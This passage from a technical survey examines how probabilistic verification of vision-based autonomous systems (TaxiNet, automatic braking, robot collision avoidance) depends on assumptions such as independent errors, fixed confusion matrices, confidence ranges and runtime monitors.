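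That last result depends on two simplifications. One is that every image has the same 82.1% chance of passing, although the rate in the table varies with the heading. With a failure rate of 17.9%, the probability of ten failures in a row is about three in 100 million. For an aircraft heading straight, the failure rate is 21.3% and the probability is nearly six times as high, but still negligible.

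The other simplification, which matters far more, is that the chain treats the images as independent, so one failure does not make the next more likely. But the aircraft in the model does not move between attempts, so if low sun made the first image fail, it will still be there for the next nine. If every image failed in 17.9% of situations and none failed in the rest, the overall pass rate would be the same, but the system would abort in 17.9% of situations instead of three in 100 million. The formula is reliable only to the extent that the images are independent, and the same is true of the rule that confirms a belief over several frames.

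Assuming independent errors also affects the accident probabilities. The chain draws a new heading error at every step, so the next step often corrects a wrong turn. If the same shadow causes the network to make errors for ten steps, the errors add up in one direction.

### One matrix per condition

Păsăreanu and colleagues openly state a third assumption, that the images met in use come from the same distribution as the test images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much this matters by dividing TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was in the centre and heading straight, TaxiNet classified 621 dark images as "centre, heading left" and only 499 correctly.

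They made a separate matrix for each condition and calculated the risk over two periods of 20 steps. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line, if it starts on the line and heads straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
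| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One matrix for all images | 30.7% |

A single matrix overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. It also implies that the light can change at every step, whereas real darkness lasts for many steps.

An operator may not know in advance how often the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that holds for any order of conditions. The engineer has to find a requirement on the aircraft's position with two properties. If it holds at the start of a period, the probability of an error in that period is at most $\epsilon$ under every listed condition, and if no error occurs, the requirement holds again at the end. The probability of an error over $k$ periods is then at most

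$$1 - (1 - \epsilon)^k$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound for 50 periods is about 39%. The true risk may be much lower, because the rule assumes the worst condition every time. The guarantee covers only the conditions on the list, so it does not apply to fog if nobody collected images in fog. It also assumes the frequencies in each matrix are exact.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A matrix from a finite test set has sampling error. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, so the chain gives that error a probability of zero. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the accident probabilities to allow for such uncertainty, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in the data. The calculation was also slow and could not go beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

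Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put the uncertainty into the model itself. Their interval Markov decision process gives each transition a range of probabilities, and Prism looks for the values within those ranges that make the system least safe and most safe. They tested it on a car that brakes automatically when its network detects an obstacle ahead. The ranges come from three steps:

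1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be 95% confident in all of 20 bins together, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection rate also changes within a bin. The amount comes from a smooth curve fitted to all the data.

For the vehicle in the warehouse, 20 false denials in 1,000 images give a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 3.1% for the true rate. With similar intervals for the other two outcomes, the 2.2% chance of hitting an obstacle becomes a range from 1.3% to 3.5%.

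Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the range contains the true probability that the system stays safe. The theorem assumes that the widening in step 3 is at least as large as the real variation within each bin. This assumption largely held in their tests, but they did not prove it.

They checked the result in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the network YOLO11 had to detect a parked car. The approaching car started each run 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and it crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The range from the full method agreed with this crash rate for every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the range agreed only for narrow bins. An older method, which uses observed detection rates without intervals, gave a single figure that disagreed with the crash rate at every bin width.

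The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the images as independent. The 181,000 images came from 500 approaches to the same obstacle, about 360 from each, and images from one approach resemble each other. The wide margins from step 3 may have made up for this in the experiment.

### Checking the ranges in a new place

Error-rate ranges estimated in one environment may not hold in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) measure how well they do. They build an interval model from the original data and calculate a minimum probability of safe behaviour, $1-\beta$. Then they collect labelled data in the new environment and use Bayes' theorem to infer which error rates are plausible there. Their confidence that the old model still applies, $1-\gamma$, is the share of these plausible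 rates that lies inside the old ranges.

The guarantee therefore has two levels. With confidence $1-\gamma$, the system behaves safely in the new environment with a probability of at least $1-\beta$. For example, an operator might learn that there is a 90% chance that the robot is at least 99% safe in the new warehouse. If the new conditions are very different, the 99% stays the same but the 90% falls sharply, because the old calculation no longer provides much evidence that the robot is safe.

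Combining the results for individual states is difficult because the theorem applies only if the error rates of all states lie inside their ranges at once. If 100 states each meet this condition with a confidence of 0.99, independently of each other, the confidence for all of them together is only 0.37. Peper and colleagues' example of a car climbing a hill has over a thousand states. They report the median confidence over the states, because states with little data would otherwise lower the figure. The median distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar environments well, but the theorem does not cover it, because half of the states may have a lower confidence.

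More training data can also lower the confidence, because it narrows the ranges and even a slight change in conditions can then put the new error rates outside them. A low $1-\gamma$ means the old calculation may not apply, but the system could still be just as safe as before.

### Repairing the network and the controller in use

In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) respond to a shift by repeating the DeepDECS process while the robot is working. A monitor regularly measures the network's accuracy on recent inputs. If accuracy falls below 90%, a second copy of the software retrains the network partly on its recorded mistakes, makes a new confusion matrix and searches for new controller settings, while the first copy keeps controlling the robot. The two copies then swap roles.

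In their worked example, the network at first misses 10 of 210 collision courses, and Prism gives a 93.51% probability of no collision. After a shift, it misses 1,200 of 1,300 and the probability falls to 78.78%. They then simulated about 150,000 steps in each of two shifting environments:

| Environment | Measure | With repair | Without repair | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the whole range | Accuracy | 85.9% | 68.6% | 50.1% |
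| Inputs from the whole range | No collision | 90.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Inputs that drift over time | Accuracy | 80.2% | 70.6% | 50.0% |
| Inputs that drift over time | No collision | 91.3% | 82.5% | 84.1% |

The robot met its 90% target on average with repair. Without repair, it predicted more accurately than a robot that guessed at random but was less safe, because random guessing makes the robot wait more often, which prevents some collisions.

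This method offers the least formal assurance of the four. Each new controller meets the requirement for the latest matrix, but the robot runs with an outdated controller until the monitor detects the shift and the repair is complete. The 90% is an average from simulation, and no theorem guarantees it. The monitor also requires the true answer for each recent input. A simulator can supply that, but when a real robot waits, there is no way to observe whether it would have collided.

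The two Prism figures are also wrong because the model counts some safe departures as collisions. A hand calculation reproduces both figures exactly, but only if it does the same. In the chain, a collision means that the robot sets off while a variable has the value "on collision course". Suppose the robot correctly waits, looks again and finds that the other robot has gone. Nothing resets the variable, so when the robot sets off, the chain records a collision with a robot that is no longer there. The code that Calinescu and colleagues printed for the same problem does this too. Without the false collisions, the probability of no collision is 98.7% before the shift and 79.1% after it, so the shift lowers it by almost 20 percentage points instead of 15. Prism solved the equations correctly in both cases. An engineer can catch such errors by comparing the chain with a simulation or working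 through a small case by hand.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Some of the assumptions behind these calculations are easy to check while the system runs. Dennis does this for the two assumptions about the driver's pedal use that shortened the cruise-control agent's proof.

The assumptions are written as a trace expression, a formal description of which events may follow which. Software turns this expression into the environment that AJPF uses for the proof. The monitor in the running car uses the same expression, so the proof and the monitor share the same assumptions. The monitor checks each event against those the expression allows next and reports a violation if the event is not among them. The car can then log the event, hand control to the driver or switch to a safe mode.

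A monitor can detect a violation of a rule about pedals from a single event, but to check a confusion matrix it has to count over many inputs. Two missed obstacles in a row don't disprove a miss rate of 2%, because a network with that rate will sometimes miss two in a row. To measure the error rates themselves, the monitor also needs labels.

Other numbers in the chain can be checked without labels. If a quarter of inputs are on a collision course, DeepDECS's counts imply that 56.6% of predictions should pass the confidence check. Over 1,000 independent predictions, the observed share should stay within about five percentage points of that. If it falls to 45%, either the inputs have changed or collision courses have become more common, and either way the safety calculation no longer applies.

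A monitor can test TaxiNet's independence assumption in the same way, by counting how often one failed image follows another. In the chain, this happens 17.9% of the time. If the logged rate is 80% instead, and each result depends only on the one before, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 2.4%, and the system will abort far more often than calculated.
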